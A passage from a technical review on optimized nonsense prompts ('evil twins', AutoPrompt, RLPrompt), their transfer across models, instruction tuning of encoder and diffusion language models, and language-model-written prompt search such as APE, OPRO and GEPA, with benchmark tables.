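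Both kinds of prompt stop working when shuffled, so neither is just a set of keywords. They may fail partly because shuffling separates fragments of the same word. The evil-twins paper found that sensitivity to order depends on the model. Shuffling changed the output more for the original prompt than for its twin in nearly every pair for the Pythia models, but in only a quarter of the pairs for Mistral.

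Another test in the same paper seems to contradict the idea of filler tokens. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens of a prompt with a marker for an unknown token. This usually changed the output more for twins than for readable prompts, and in several models replacing almost any token of a twin had some effect.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens in each position and found some that did no harm, while the marker is a single, unusual replacement. They also counted a replacement as harmless if the model still wrote the same words, whereas the KL divergence measures any shift in the probabilities. A filler might therefore change the continuation's probability without changing which continuation is most probable.

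### Is there a separate pathway?

Kervadec and colleagues found that nonsense prompts activate different units than ordinary text does, while Rakotonirina and colleagues found that models process nonsense much like ordinary text. Baroni, Franzon and Kervadec worked on both papers. The findings conflict only if activating different units means processing the text differently. A recipe and a court judgment presumably activate different units too, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the model has a special mechanism for recipes.

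A stronger claim would be that some units matter for nonsense prompts but not for readable ones. Switching those units off should then disable only the nonsense prompts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They found evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model they trained on children's stories.

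They first trained classifiers to tell a twin from its original using the model's internal vector at the last token. The classifiers were highly accurate, even with only a few of the vector's numbers. They were close to chance at telling readable prompts from other readable prompts or from random tokens. The result for random tokens is surprising, but it suggests that the classifiers detected something specific to twins and not just unfamiliar text.

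Melamed, McCabe and Huang then set the most distinctive numbers to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this damaged the readable prompts about as much as their nonsense twins, though the researchers had expected it to damage the twins more. It also damaged both more than zeroing random numbers did. The numbers that best distinguish nonsense from readable text are therefore also important for processing readable text. This counts against a separate mechanism for nonsense, although the experiment used different models and a different task from those of Kervadec and colleagues, and it zeroed numbers in the vector between layers rather than units within them.

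They also compared each twin with its original by converting the last token's vector into next-token probabilities at every layer. In instruction-tuned models, the two sets of probabilities were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In models without instruction tuning, they tended to differ more from the start but also converged late. A model can therefore be in clearly different internal states for two prompts and still produce nearly the same output.

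For the two models whose training data Melamed, McCabe and Huang had, the twins contained more tokens that were rare in that data than the originals did. They suggest, but did not test, that rare tokens appear too seldom in training for the model to learn to handle them well, and that these tokens therefore give the search a stronger signal. Most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search with no preference for common tokens would pick many rare ones anyway.

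A few known prompts suggest that something like the last-token effect also occurs in RoBERTa. In the sentiment template, the blank comes straight after the prompt. AutoPrompt's best prompt for SST-2 ends in "totally", one from RLPrompt ends in "downright", and one from PIN ends in "consistently". "Absolutely" alone did nearly as well as RLPrompt's full prompts. All four adverbs lead naturally into "great" or "terrible", but these few examples are not a random sample. In the news template, the blank comes at the front, so a similar effect would have to involve the prompt's first token.

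### Nonsense prompts in chat models

Vicuna is instruction-tuned, so the evil twins show that a chat model can respond to nonsense. The 2025 paper by Melamed, McCabe and Huang allows a more direct comparison, because eight of its models come in versions with and without instruction tuning. For each version, the researchers searched for twins of 1,200 readable prompts and kept those with a KL divergence of at most 10.

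| Model | Twins without instruction tuning | Twins with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 1,144 | 1,079 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 1,073 | 1,118 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 887 | 682 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 671 | 1,081 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 532 | 1,079 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 891 | 765 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 638 | 624 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,156 | 1,068 |

The search succeeded for 73 percent of the prompts on models without instruction tuning and 78 percent on models with it. The two Qwen models account for the whole increase, and in five of the eight pairs the success rate fell slightly. Instruction tuning changes how varied a model's replies are, so the same limit on KL divergence may be easier to meet in one version of a model than in the other. But there is no sign that instruction tuning generally makes models stop responding to nonsense.

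Instruction tuning may change how the prompts are built. When Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated their deletion test on OLMo-7B, another open decoder, they could shorten 60 percent of its nonsense prompts, but only 27 percent of those for the instruction-tuned version. Most of the latter needed all ten tokens. Both figures come from just over 100 prompts.

The twins found on Vicuna also worked on much larger chat models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to each model and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well the replies answered the original readable prompts. GPT-4's replies got the top rating for 62 of the prompts and the lowest for 31. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75, Claude 3 Sonnet for 54 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Vicuna got the top rating for only 71, so GPT-4 did almost as well as the model the twins came from.

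Part of this success could come from the readable fragments. A capable chat model given "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" might work out that the user wants two ways to aerate soil, just as it can understand a message full of typos. The experiment doesn't show how much of the success comes from this ability and how much from the model's response to the rest of the string.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly studied models' ability to recover meaning from garbled text. They searched for unreadable versions of ordinary sentences that models could translate back into the originals. Each search began by shuffling a sentence's words and inserting exclamation marks between them. It then swapped tokens to raise the probability that Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna would recover the sentence.

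They then put the unreadable text in front of questions in plain English. One set of questions asked for simple facts about invented people and companies, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy arithmetic problems. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Shuffled" is the text the search started from.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unreadable | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unreadable |
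|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct (used in the search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

GPT-4o lost 10 points on the factual questions and 42 on the arithmetic. One likely reason is that a few keywords are enough to answer a simple question, but an arithmetic problem also requires knowing what each number refers to. One problem began with seven starfish that had five arms each and a "seastar" that had 14. The unreadable version kept "7", "seastar", "5", "14" and "starfish", but didn't show how many arms each animal had.

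Since the strings keep many of the original words, these results do not show that arbitrary gibberish has a meaning for language models. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse. But accuracy was far higher with the search than with the shuffled text, so the search did add something. Deleting tokens one at a time showed that the original words mostly affected the model's final vector more than the added junk did. This resembles the division into keywords and less important tokens in Pythia.

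Models have some of this ability before instruction tuning. Duan and colleagues also tested versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning, using eight worked examples in the input to show what kind of answer was wanted. With unreadable text, Mistral solved 38 percent of the arithmetic problems and Llama solved 42 percent, compared with 71 and 87 percent with the original text.

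Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 instructions with good answers, using either shortened readable instructions or unreadable versions of them. On ordinary requests, the models trained on unreadable instructions won 47 to 52 percent of comparisons with those trained on readable ones. Replacing the instructions with random tokens gave clearly worse results. The unreadable text must therefore have kept enough of the instructions for a model to learn how requests relate to answers.

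### Deleting words from worked examples

Nonsense can also improve a chat model's accuracy on classification. PromptQuine, a more elaborate version of Wang and colleagues' method of deleting tokens from worked examples, keeps a population of copies of the prompt and deletes one to four random tokens from some of them. The copies that score best on the piecewise reward used in RLPrompt are the most likely to produce the next generation. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on six classification datasets.

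| Prompt | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| One worked example | 69.6 |
| One worked example after PromptQuine | 77.5 |
| Four worked examples | 72.0 |
| Four worked examples after PromptQuine | 81.3 |
| RLPrompt | 67.5 |
| Readable instructions from an automatic search, plus one worked example | 75.8 |

Deleting words from an example helped more than adding three complete examples. Deletion raised accuracy by 20 points for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, but by less than one point for film reviews, where accuracy was already 96 percent. Accuracy after deletion also varied with layout, ranging from 60.8 to 75.1 percent on an entailment dataset across three templates that differed only in details such as separators and signal words.

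The resulting prompts are ungrammatical, but many still make sense. In an early test, InstructGPT scored 81.5 percent on arithmetic problems when instructed to work step by step and be sure of the right answer. Wang and colleagues then deleted five small words, such as "to" and "the", from the instruction. This left "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which is still understandable, and the score rose to 86.7 percent.

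The search also left much of the worked examples' structure intact, including many label words. Deleting those words afterwards lowered accuracy slightly on average, but deleting the whole answer part, such as "Sentiment: great", usually lowered it much more. The chat model was therefore still using the remaining pairs of inputs and answers.

On RoBERTa-large, RLPrompt beat one labelled example per class, but on Llama it fell slightly short of a single worked example. On the task of rewriting reviews, its prompts gave Llama a joint score of 4.1 when the model always wrote its most probable next token, compared with 54.4 for a worked example. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of instruction tuning, but token-level search helps less when readable prompts already work well.

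Instruction tuning therefore seems to let people control models through readable instructions without removing the models' response to nonsense. In experiments by Duan and colleagues, GPT-4o responded to both in a single input, answering a plain question about a passage that no person could read. Most of the chat models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may respond to nonsense more or less strongly.

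### Moving prompts between models

Deng and colleagues tested whether prompts found on one model also work on others. They found two-token prompts for SST-2 on three sizes of RoBERTa and four sizes of GPT-2, then tried them on all seven models. A prompt that works on several models must rely on something they share, while one that works only on the model used to find it probably exploits some accident of that model's weights.

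Their chart of the results has a labelling error. The caption says the columns are the models used to find the prompts, but the axis labels say the rows are. The text supports the axis labels, because it says that prompts found with RoBERTa-base do as well or better on RoBERTa-large, which is true only if the rows are the models used in the search. The table follows the axis labels and shows part of the results, in percent.

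| Model used in the search | On distilled RoBERTa | On RoBERTa-base | On RoBERTa-large | On GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled RoBERTa | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.3 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.8 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.0 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 88.1 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer well from small models to large ones but much less well in the other direction. In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues report the opposite for the Pythia family. They searched for twins on models of different sizes, then compared each twin's KL divergence on another model with its divergence on the model used in the search. Twins from large models worked very well on smaller ones, but twins from small models did worse on larger ones.

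The disagreement may come mostly from how Deng and colleagues judge success. Accuracy on the new model depends on how good that model is as well as on how well the prompt suits it, and larger models tend to be better at the task. Comparing each transferred prompt with prompts found on the new model itself removes the larger model's advantage. RoBERTa-large's prompts scored 76.8 percent on distilled RoBERTa, just 1.7 points below distilled RoBERTa's own prompts. Distilled RoBERTa's prompts scored about the same on RoBERTa-large, but this was 13.5 points below RoBERTa-large's own prompts.

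Across all pairs of RoBERTa models, prompts lost about 8 points on this measure when moved to a larger model and about 4 when moved to a smaller one. For GPT-2, the losses were about 6 and 5 points. These differences are too small to establish that prompts transfer better in one direction, but they no longer conflict with the Pythia results.

The transfers between RoBERTa and GPT-2 are more relevant to whether findings about decoders apply to encoders. Prompts found on GPT-2 medium scored 90.5 percent on RoBERTa-large, practically the same as prompts found on RoBERTa-large itself and well above the manual prompt's 82.8 percent. So the two kinds of model seem to respond to many of the same things, at least for short sentiment prompts. It probably helps that RoBERTa and GPT-2 split text into the same tokens.

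Readable prompts transferred from one CLIP model to another much better than nonsense prompts did in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2026). CLIP turns images and text into vectors and measures how similar they are. To classify a photo, the program compares it with a text for each class, such as "a photo of a pug", and picks the closest. Jin and colleagues used 16 labelled images per class to find better texts on one version of CLIP, then tried them on a larger version. The table shows average accuracy over eleven datasets, in percent.

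| Text for each class | Smaller CLIP (used in the search) | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" and the class name | 56.0 | 71.1 |
| Nonsense found by a gradient search | 61.1 | 53.0 |
| Combination of many readable descriptions | 70.3 | 78.5 |

The nonsense text raised accuracy by five points on the model used in the search but lowered it by 18 points on the larger model. The text for pugs included "hey darby pls violets kissestc accept liza any". Jin and colleagues compare such strings to codes that suit only one model, and suggest that prompts transfer better between models when they stay close to fluent language.

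The methods differ in more than readability. The readable method combines up to 50 classifiers, each with its own set of descriptions, and Jin and colleagues had to adapt the gradient search to a task it wasn't designed for. But the study also tested a method that uses only one set of readable descriptions. After transfer to larger models, this method also improved on the plain template, while the nonsense again fell far below the template. Combining many classifiers therefore can't explain the whole gap.

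Other evidence suggests that the readable parts of a nonsense prompt help it transfer between language models. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work in which the nonsense prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on word order. Prompts that work through keywords would show this pattern, because different models learn similar meanings for common words but may treat rare fragments differently.

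## Whether architecture, size or training makes the difference

RoBERTa-large differs from a chat model in architecture, size and instruction tuning. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing an instruction-tuned encoder with a decoder of about the same size, models of different sizes within one family, and the same model before and after instruction tuning. Most of the available comparisons report benchmark accuracy, which is weaker evidence than the tests with rewordings, changed meanings and new tasks, because a model can have the information needed to answer a question and still not follow an instruction about how to use it.

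### A small encoder that answers with one token

Clavié and colleagues made ModernBERT-Large-Instruct by tuning an encoder on 20 million examples from FLAN. They began with 396 million examples and kept the roughly 120 million that had single-token answers. They then removed the data they needed for testing and cut down the largest datasets. In 80 percent of the training examples, the model had to predict the masked answer.

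The other 20 percent of the examples are the result of a mistake. Clavié and colleagues meant to mix in ordinary masked text so that the model wouldn't forget its earlier training, but a bug gave every masked token in these examples the same meaningless label. The faulty version scored 43.1 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each. The corrected version scored 41.8 percent, and a version trained only on masked answers scored 37.1. The faulty version also scored highest when they repeated the training with different random seeds. The researchers suspect that the useless examples keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. A detail unrelated to instructions changed the score by six points, so small gaps between models' scores don't mean much.

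The table compares the encoder with decoders that Clavié and colleagues chose. MMLU-Pro is a harder test with ten options per question. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Type | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct (395M) | Encoder | 43.1 | 17.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Decoder | 35.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Decoder | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Decoder | 45.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Decoder | 59.7 | 32.1 |

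The encoder beat both decoders of about its own size, so an encoder can answer plain-text questions without a prompt search. Its lead may come from its instruction tuning rather than its architecture, because the decoders' names are those of the versions without instruction tuning.

The encoder's results on new classification tasks were uneven. It scored 85.5 at judging whether a research paper's impact statement raised AI safety risks, though on only 50 examples. It scored 53.3 at recognising sentences about bad reactions to medicines, and 20.6 at distinguishing three levels of reading difficulty. A RoBERTa-large tuned by a different method scored 40.7 on the reading difficulty task.

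### Writing a reply by filling in blanks

Filling one blank doesn't test whether a model would follow a request for a paragraph. In *dLLM*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT to write whole replies. dLLM is their software for diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in blanks over several rounds. During training on conversations, the program leaves the user's message intact and masks a random share of the reply, from none to all of it, and the model predicts the missing tokens. dLLM's *BERT Chat* explains that ordinary encoder training, which masks only 15 to 30 percent of a text, doesn't prepare a model to start from nothing but blanks.

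To produce a reply, a program typically does the following:

1. It appends a row of mask tokens to the user's message.
2. The model predicts a token for every blank at once.
3. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the others again.
4. It runs the model again on the partly filled reply, and repeats until no blanks are left.

With eight blanks and four rounds, the program can keep two tokens per round. If asked for the capital of Spain, the model might fill in "Madrid" and the full stop first, then "capital" and "Spain", and the small words last. If the reply doesn't need all the blanks, the model fills the rest with end-of-text tokens.

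The table shows how the larger ModernBERT-chat model did on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | ModernBERT-large-chat | GPT-2 medium | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Qwen1.5-0.5B before chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9.3 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 25.6 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| MMLU | 29.6 | 22.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
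| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 40.9 | 39.4 | 36.9 | 48.2 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 46.3 | 55.5 | 41.2 | 48.6 |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 49.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 55.0 |

The encoder beat GPT-2 medium on five benchmarks and Qwen's chat model on four. GPT-2 has no instruction tuning, so that comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. The Qwen scores come from other publications, and Zhou and colleagues found that a single change in how a diffusion model generates text can sharply lower its score. WinoGrande has two options per question, so a score of 49 percent is no better than guessing.

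In the last two columns, Qwen's chat version did worse than the untuned version on every benchmark. Its developers tuned it to respond to requests, so the tuning is unlikely to have made it worse at following instructions. More likely, the benchmarks mostly measure something else, which is a reason for caution about all such tables.

### Larger encoders

In *Are BERT Family Good Instruction Followers?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared three architectures at roughly three billion parameters. They tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on part of xP3, a collection of instructions, and compared the resulting model, Instruct-XMLR, with two existing models tuned on xP3. They tested the models on types of tasks that were not in the tuning data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

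| Task | Instruct-XMLR (encoder, 3.5B) | BLOOMZ (decoder, 3B) | mT0 (encoder-decoder, 3.7B) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 64.6 | 51.9 | 62.7 | 50 |
| XNLI (entailment) | 51.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 33 |
| XWinograd (resolving references) | 58.2 | 52.3 | 58.4 | 50 |

The encoder beat the decoder on all three tasks and roughly matched the encoder-decoder, although it was trained on only 1/25 as many tokens of instruction data as each of them. The models' earlier training also differed, so BLOOMZ's low scores may have little to do with its being a decoder. But the results are evidence against the idea that encoders can't use instructions.

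Architecture did cause one failure. Instruct-XMLR can't start generating an answer until its length is set. In one version of the XWinograd task, the possible answers were "True", which is one token in this model's vocabulary, and "False", which is two. With one blank the model always answered "True", and with two it always answered "False", whatever the sentence was. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by switching to "Yes" and "No", which are the same length. When the model predicted the length itself on the original version, it chose correctly only 42 percent of the time.

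Instruct-XMLR also gave disorganised answers when the input contained worked examples. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to encoders reading in both directions. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt this explanation in *Diffusion Language Models Can Perform Many Tasks with Scaling and Instruction-Finetuning*, which shows that a model that reads in both directions can still learn from examples. They also tuned XLM-R, but with a diffusion method. When they removed the instruction from a German-to-English translation task, adding a worked example to the input raised the largest model's score from 4.2 to 19.2 out of 100.

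LLaDA is a larger case. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained this model of 8 billion parameters from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of instructions and answers. Like an encoder, it reads the whole text at once and learns by filling in masked tokens. Its training differs from RoBERTa's mainly in the share of masked tokens, *t*, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1 for each text. Training minimises

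> loss = average of (1/*t*) × Σ<sub>masked *i*</sub> −log P(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | text with masks)

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the original token at position *i*. Dividing by *t* balances lightly and heavily masked texts. In a text of 100 tokens, *t* = 0.1 leaves about 10 terms in the sum, each multiplied by 10, and *t* = 0.5 leaves about 50 terms, each multiplied by 2.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to a controlled test of architecture. Nie and colleagues trained a LLaDA model and a next-token model, each with one billion parameters, using the same data and settings. They also trained larger pairs that matched less exactly. Over six benchmarks, the two kinds of model improved at a similar overall rate as the researchers used more computing power. The masked models did better on MMLU and GSM8K and worse on a test of physical common sense. None of these models had instruction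 tuning, so the experiment tests general ability rather than instruction following.

The best figure for how well LLaDA follows instructions comes from *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the tuned LLaDA scored 62.2 on IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check, such as a required format or length. In a sample conversation, LLaDA also translated two lines of a poem into Chinese and then, when the user asked only for German, into German. Asked for a poem of five sentences that each start with "C", it wrote five such clauses but joined them with commas into one sentence. Nie and colleagues picked these examples, but an untrained reader would recognise them as chat behaviour, even though LLaDA works by filling in blanks.

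Ye and colleagues also converted a decoder, Llama 3.1 8B, by letting every position read the whole text and training it further to fill in masked tokens. After both versions were trained on arithmetic problems from GSM8K, the converted model solved 42.8 percent of the test problems and the ordinary decoder solved 40.4 percent. The comparison is a little artificial, because the ordinary decoder had solved nearly 80 percent before the arithmetic training.

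### Size

The translation task is also the best evidence about size. Ye and colleagues tuned four sizes of XLM-R on a FLAN collection with all German removed, then told the models to translate German into English. The models had seen German in their earlier training, but never in an instruction. For comparison, Ye and colleagues tuned the same models on the full, larger FLAN collection of 2022. Parameter counts exclude embeddings.

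| Parameters | Score, tuned without German | Score, tuned on the full 2022 collection |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 7.2 | 21.3 |
| 304 million | 22.5 | 25.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 27.3 | 28.1 |
| 9.7 billion | 28.7 | 29.6 |

An ordinary translation model trained on 160,000 sentence pairs scored 33.3. The larger encoders came fairly close without any German instructions, although Ye and colleagues helped them by giving them the correct length of each translation.

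Size mattered most when the task was new. The smallest model did 14 points worse when trained on the collection that lacked German, while the largest did less than one point worse. The two collections differ in other ways, so the missing German may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern is what one would expect if small models mostly learn the tasks they are trained on, while larger ones learn something more general about instructions.

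With neither the instruction nor a demonstration, the three larger models scored between 2.6 and 4.4, so nearly all of their success depended on the words of the instruction. This comes closer to showing that the models follow instructions than any of the benchmark tables do, but Ye and colleagues didn't report a test with a different instruction, such as one asking for French. A model that responded to any instruction about German by producing English would get the same scores.

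Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend when they kept the encoder architecture fixed. Their largest version of Instruct-XMLR, with 3.5 billion parameters, reached 51.8 percent accuracy on XNLI, compared with 38.6 percent for the smallest, with 270 million. It also scored about six points higher on each of the other two tasks. The trend also appears in encoder-decoders. Clavié and colleagues cite Flan-T5, a 2022 family tuned on FLAN, in which the larger versions gained a lot from instruction tuning and the smallest gained much less.

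Recent chat models with fewer than a billion parameters are still weak at following instructions. In the reversed-task tests, Qwen3.5-0.8B almost never chose a wrong option when told to, whereas the 27-billion-parameter version usually did. Clavié and colleagues left small decoders out of their classification tests because they often gave answers outside the permitted options. An encoder that fills one blank is less prone to this error, since its answer can't be longer than one token.

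However, size alone is not enough. When given no examples of Webson and Pavlick's entailment task, GPT-3, which has no instruction tuning, did much worse than T0++, an instruction-tuned model that is far smaller.

### Instruction tuning and the training before it

Comparing a model before and after tuning holds architecture and size fixed. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA trained on 12 trillion tokens, and for Qwen2.5 7B, a decoder. The table shows scores in percent. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

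| Benchmark | iLLaDA 8B, before | iLLaDA 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 89.0 | 78.9 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 56.7 | 41.1 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 65.9 | 56.7 | 84.8 |
| MBPP | 57.8 | 58.0 | 63.6 | 79.2 |

Before tuning, the two models scored about the same, averaging 63.9 and 63.3 percent over eight benchmarks. After tuning, Qwen scored much higher. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because Qwen's tuning included reinforcement learning and iLLaDA's didn't. If so, the gap between these two chat models comes mainly from how their developers tuned them rather than from the direction in which they read.

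Some gains after tuning are probably not gains in knowledge. In the original LLaDA paper, Nie and colleagues report that tuning raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 47.9 to 88.5 percent, while the MMLU score stayed at about 66. Llama 3 8B's score on the same questions rose from 53.1 to 82.4 percent. Instruction data is unlikely to have taught both models that much science. The rise probably reflects how researchers put the questions, for example whether the model writes an answer or the researchers compare the probabilities of several given ones.

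*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compares LLaDA before and after tuning on classification, which is closer to the tasks in the prompt-search experiments. The tuned version scored higher in most comparisons, as did the tuned version of Dream-7B, a masked model that its developers made from the decoder Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments don't show why. The tuned models may understand the request better, or they may just predict the label words better.

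Further training alone can also improve instruction following. Zhu and colleagues trained the tuned LLaDA on 350,000 pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely. Its IFEval score rose from 62.2 to 66.2. Its GSM8K score rose by about the same amount, so the benefit was not limited to instruction following.

The choice of instruction data matters as well. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct and ModernBERT-large-chat both start from the same 395-million-parameter encoder. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, which was trained to choose single-token answers, scored 43.1 percent on MMLU, while ModernBERT-large-chat, which was trained on conversation, scored 29.6 percent. The researchers also ran the test differently, which could account for part of the gap.

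Instruction tuning works much better on some encoders than on others. Clavié and colleagues applied ModernBERT's instruction-tuning recipe to RoBERTa-large and to GTE-en-MLM-Large, an encoder with a modern design but less varied training data.

| Encoder, after the same tuning | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Reactions to medicines | Impact statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | 43.1 | 17.2 | 53.3 | 85.5 |
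| GTE-en-MLM-Large | 36.7 | 14.5 | 20.3 | 79.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 33.1 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 44.0 |

RoBERTa-large is nearly the same size as ModernBERT-Large, also reads in both directions, and received the same tuning, but did far worse. So none of the three differences between RoBERTa and a chat model explains this gap. Clavié and colleagues think the main cause is the variety of ModernBERT's earlier training data, with its newer design a lesser cause. Three models are too few to settle that. The tuning method may also suit RoBERTa badly, since the RoBERTa-large tuned by a different method scored 75.0 on the impact statements.

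### Searching for prompts on an instruction-tuned encoder

If instruction tuning makes an encoder respond to plain requests, a prompt search on it might return readable prompts. None of the studies of tuned encoders described above ran such a search, though it would take little compute. One could run AutoPrompt or RLPrompt on ModernBERT-Large before and after instruction tuning, with the same data and label words, and compare the best nonsense prompt with a good written instruction each time.

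If the counting argument is right, the search would still return nonsense on a tuned encoder. Tuning changes how well readable prompts score, but they remain just as rare, and the search still doesn't reward fluency. This is consistent with results on decoders, where Melamed and colleagues found evil twins about as easily for tuned models as for untuned ones. The advantage of the best nonsense prompt over a written instruction should shrink, however. On untuned RoBERTa-large, RLPrompt's advantage over the manual prompts averaged seven points. If tuning removed that advantage, there would be no need to use nonsense prompts, even if the search still returned them.

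The table lists the main comparisons. The results come from different tests, so only rows that name the same test can be compared, and only roughly.

| Model | Type | Size | Instruction tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 355M | None | 68.6% average with manual prompts, 75.8% with RLPrompt |
| RoBERTa-large, tuned | Encoder | 355M | FLAN, one-token answers | MMLU 33.1% |
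| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct | Encoder | 395M | FLAN, one-token answers | MMLU 43.1% |
| ModernBERT-large-chat | Encoder | 395M | Conversations | MMLU 29.6%; writes full replies |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Decoder | 0.5B | Chat tuning | MMLU 35.0%; below its untuned version on all seven benchmarks |
| XLM-R, smallest | Encoder | 85M | FLAN without German | Translation from German 7.2 |
| XLM-R, largest | Encoder | 9.7B | FLAN without German | Translation from German 28.7 |
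| Instruct-XMLR | Encoder | 3.5B | xP3, 0.6 billion tokens | XCOPA 64.6% |
| BLOOMZ | Decoder | 3B | xP3, 15 billion tokens | XCOPA 51.9% |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | Masked diffusion, reads both ways | 8B | 4.5 million pairs | IFEval 62.2 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Masked diffusion, reads both ways | 8B | The same, plus 350,000 preference pairs | IFEval 66.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Decoder | 0.8B | Chat tuning | Ignored 95.7% of requests for a wrong answer |
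| Qwen3.5-27B | Decoder | 27B | Chat tuning | Ignored 4.2% of requests for a wrong answer |
| GPT-3 | Decoder | 175B | None | Barely above guessing on entailment without examples |

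## Searching for prompts with a language model as the writer

AutoPrompt and RLPrompt build a prompt token by token. From 2022 on, researchers also used a language model, the writer, to draft whole instructions. An executor, which can be the same model, carries out each draft on examples, and researchers use the scores to select drafts or guide the next ones. The resulting prompts are nearly always readable, but much of this readability comes from the writer, so it doesn't by itself show that chat models respond to meaning while RoBERTa does not.

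### Automatic Prompt Engineer and OPRO

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. The writer is given a few inputs with their correct outputs and generates an instruction that could have produced them. Given the pairs "cat" → "cats" and "box" → "boxes", it might write "Give the plural of the word." By default, APE samples 50 candidates. It scores them by the executor's accuracy on a small batch of examples, then tests only the high-scoring ones on more examples. It can also have the writer rephrase the best candidates and repeat the process, but this helped little.

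With InstructGPT, the instructions APE chose did at least as well as human ones on all 24 language tasks in the main test. The middle half of the scores averaged 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human instructions. APE had the advantage of choosing among 50 drafts by score, while people had checked the human instructions only for correctness. APE also improved on "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt for arithmetic. Its version began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7 to 43.0 percent.

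OPRO, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives the writer the best instructions so far with their scores, along with a few examples of the task, and prompts it to write better ones. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, followed the original procedure with 100 rounds of eight new instructions each, or at most 800 candidates, far fewer than RLPrompt tries. The original paper reports that OPRO's prompts beat human-designed ones on GSM8K and on a set of hard reasoning tasks, sometimes by more than 50 percent.

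### How GEPA revises a prompt

A score tells the writer that an instruction failed, but not why. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also gives the writer a record of what happened. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems with several prompts, for example one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. The models' weights stay fixed. The search begins with short, plain prompts and divides the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set. It then repeats these steps:

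1. It picks a candidate from the pool, which at first holds only the starting version, and selects one of the candidate's prompts to revise.
2. It runs the system on three examples from the feedback set and records the inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. An evaluation program scores each run and, where possible, adds an explanation in words, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that the search missed.
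4. The writer receives the current prompt with all these records and drafts a new version.
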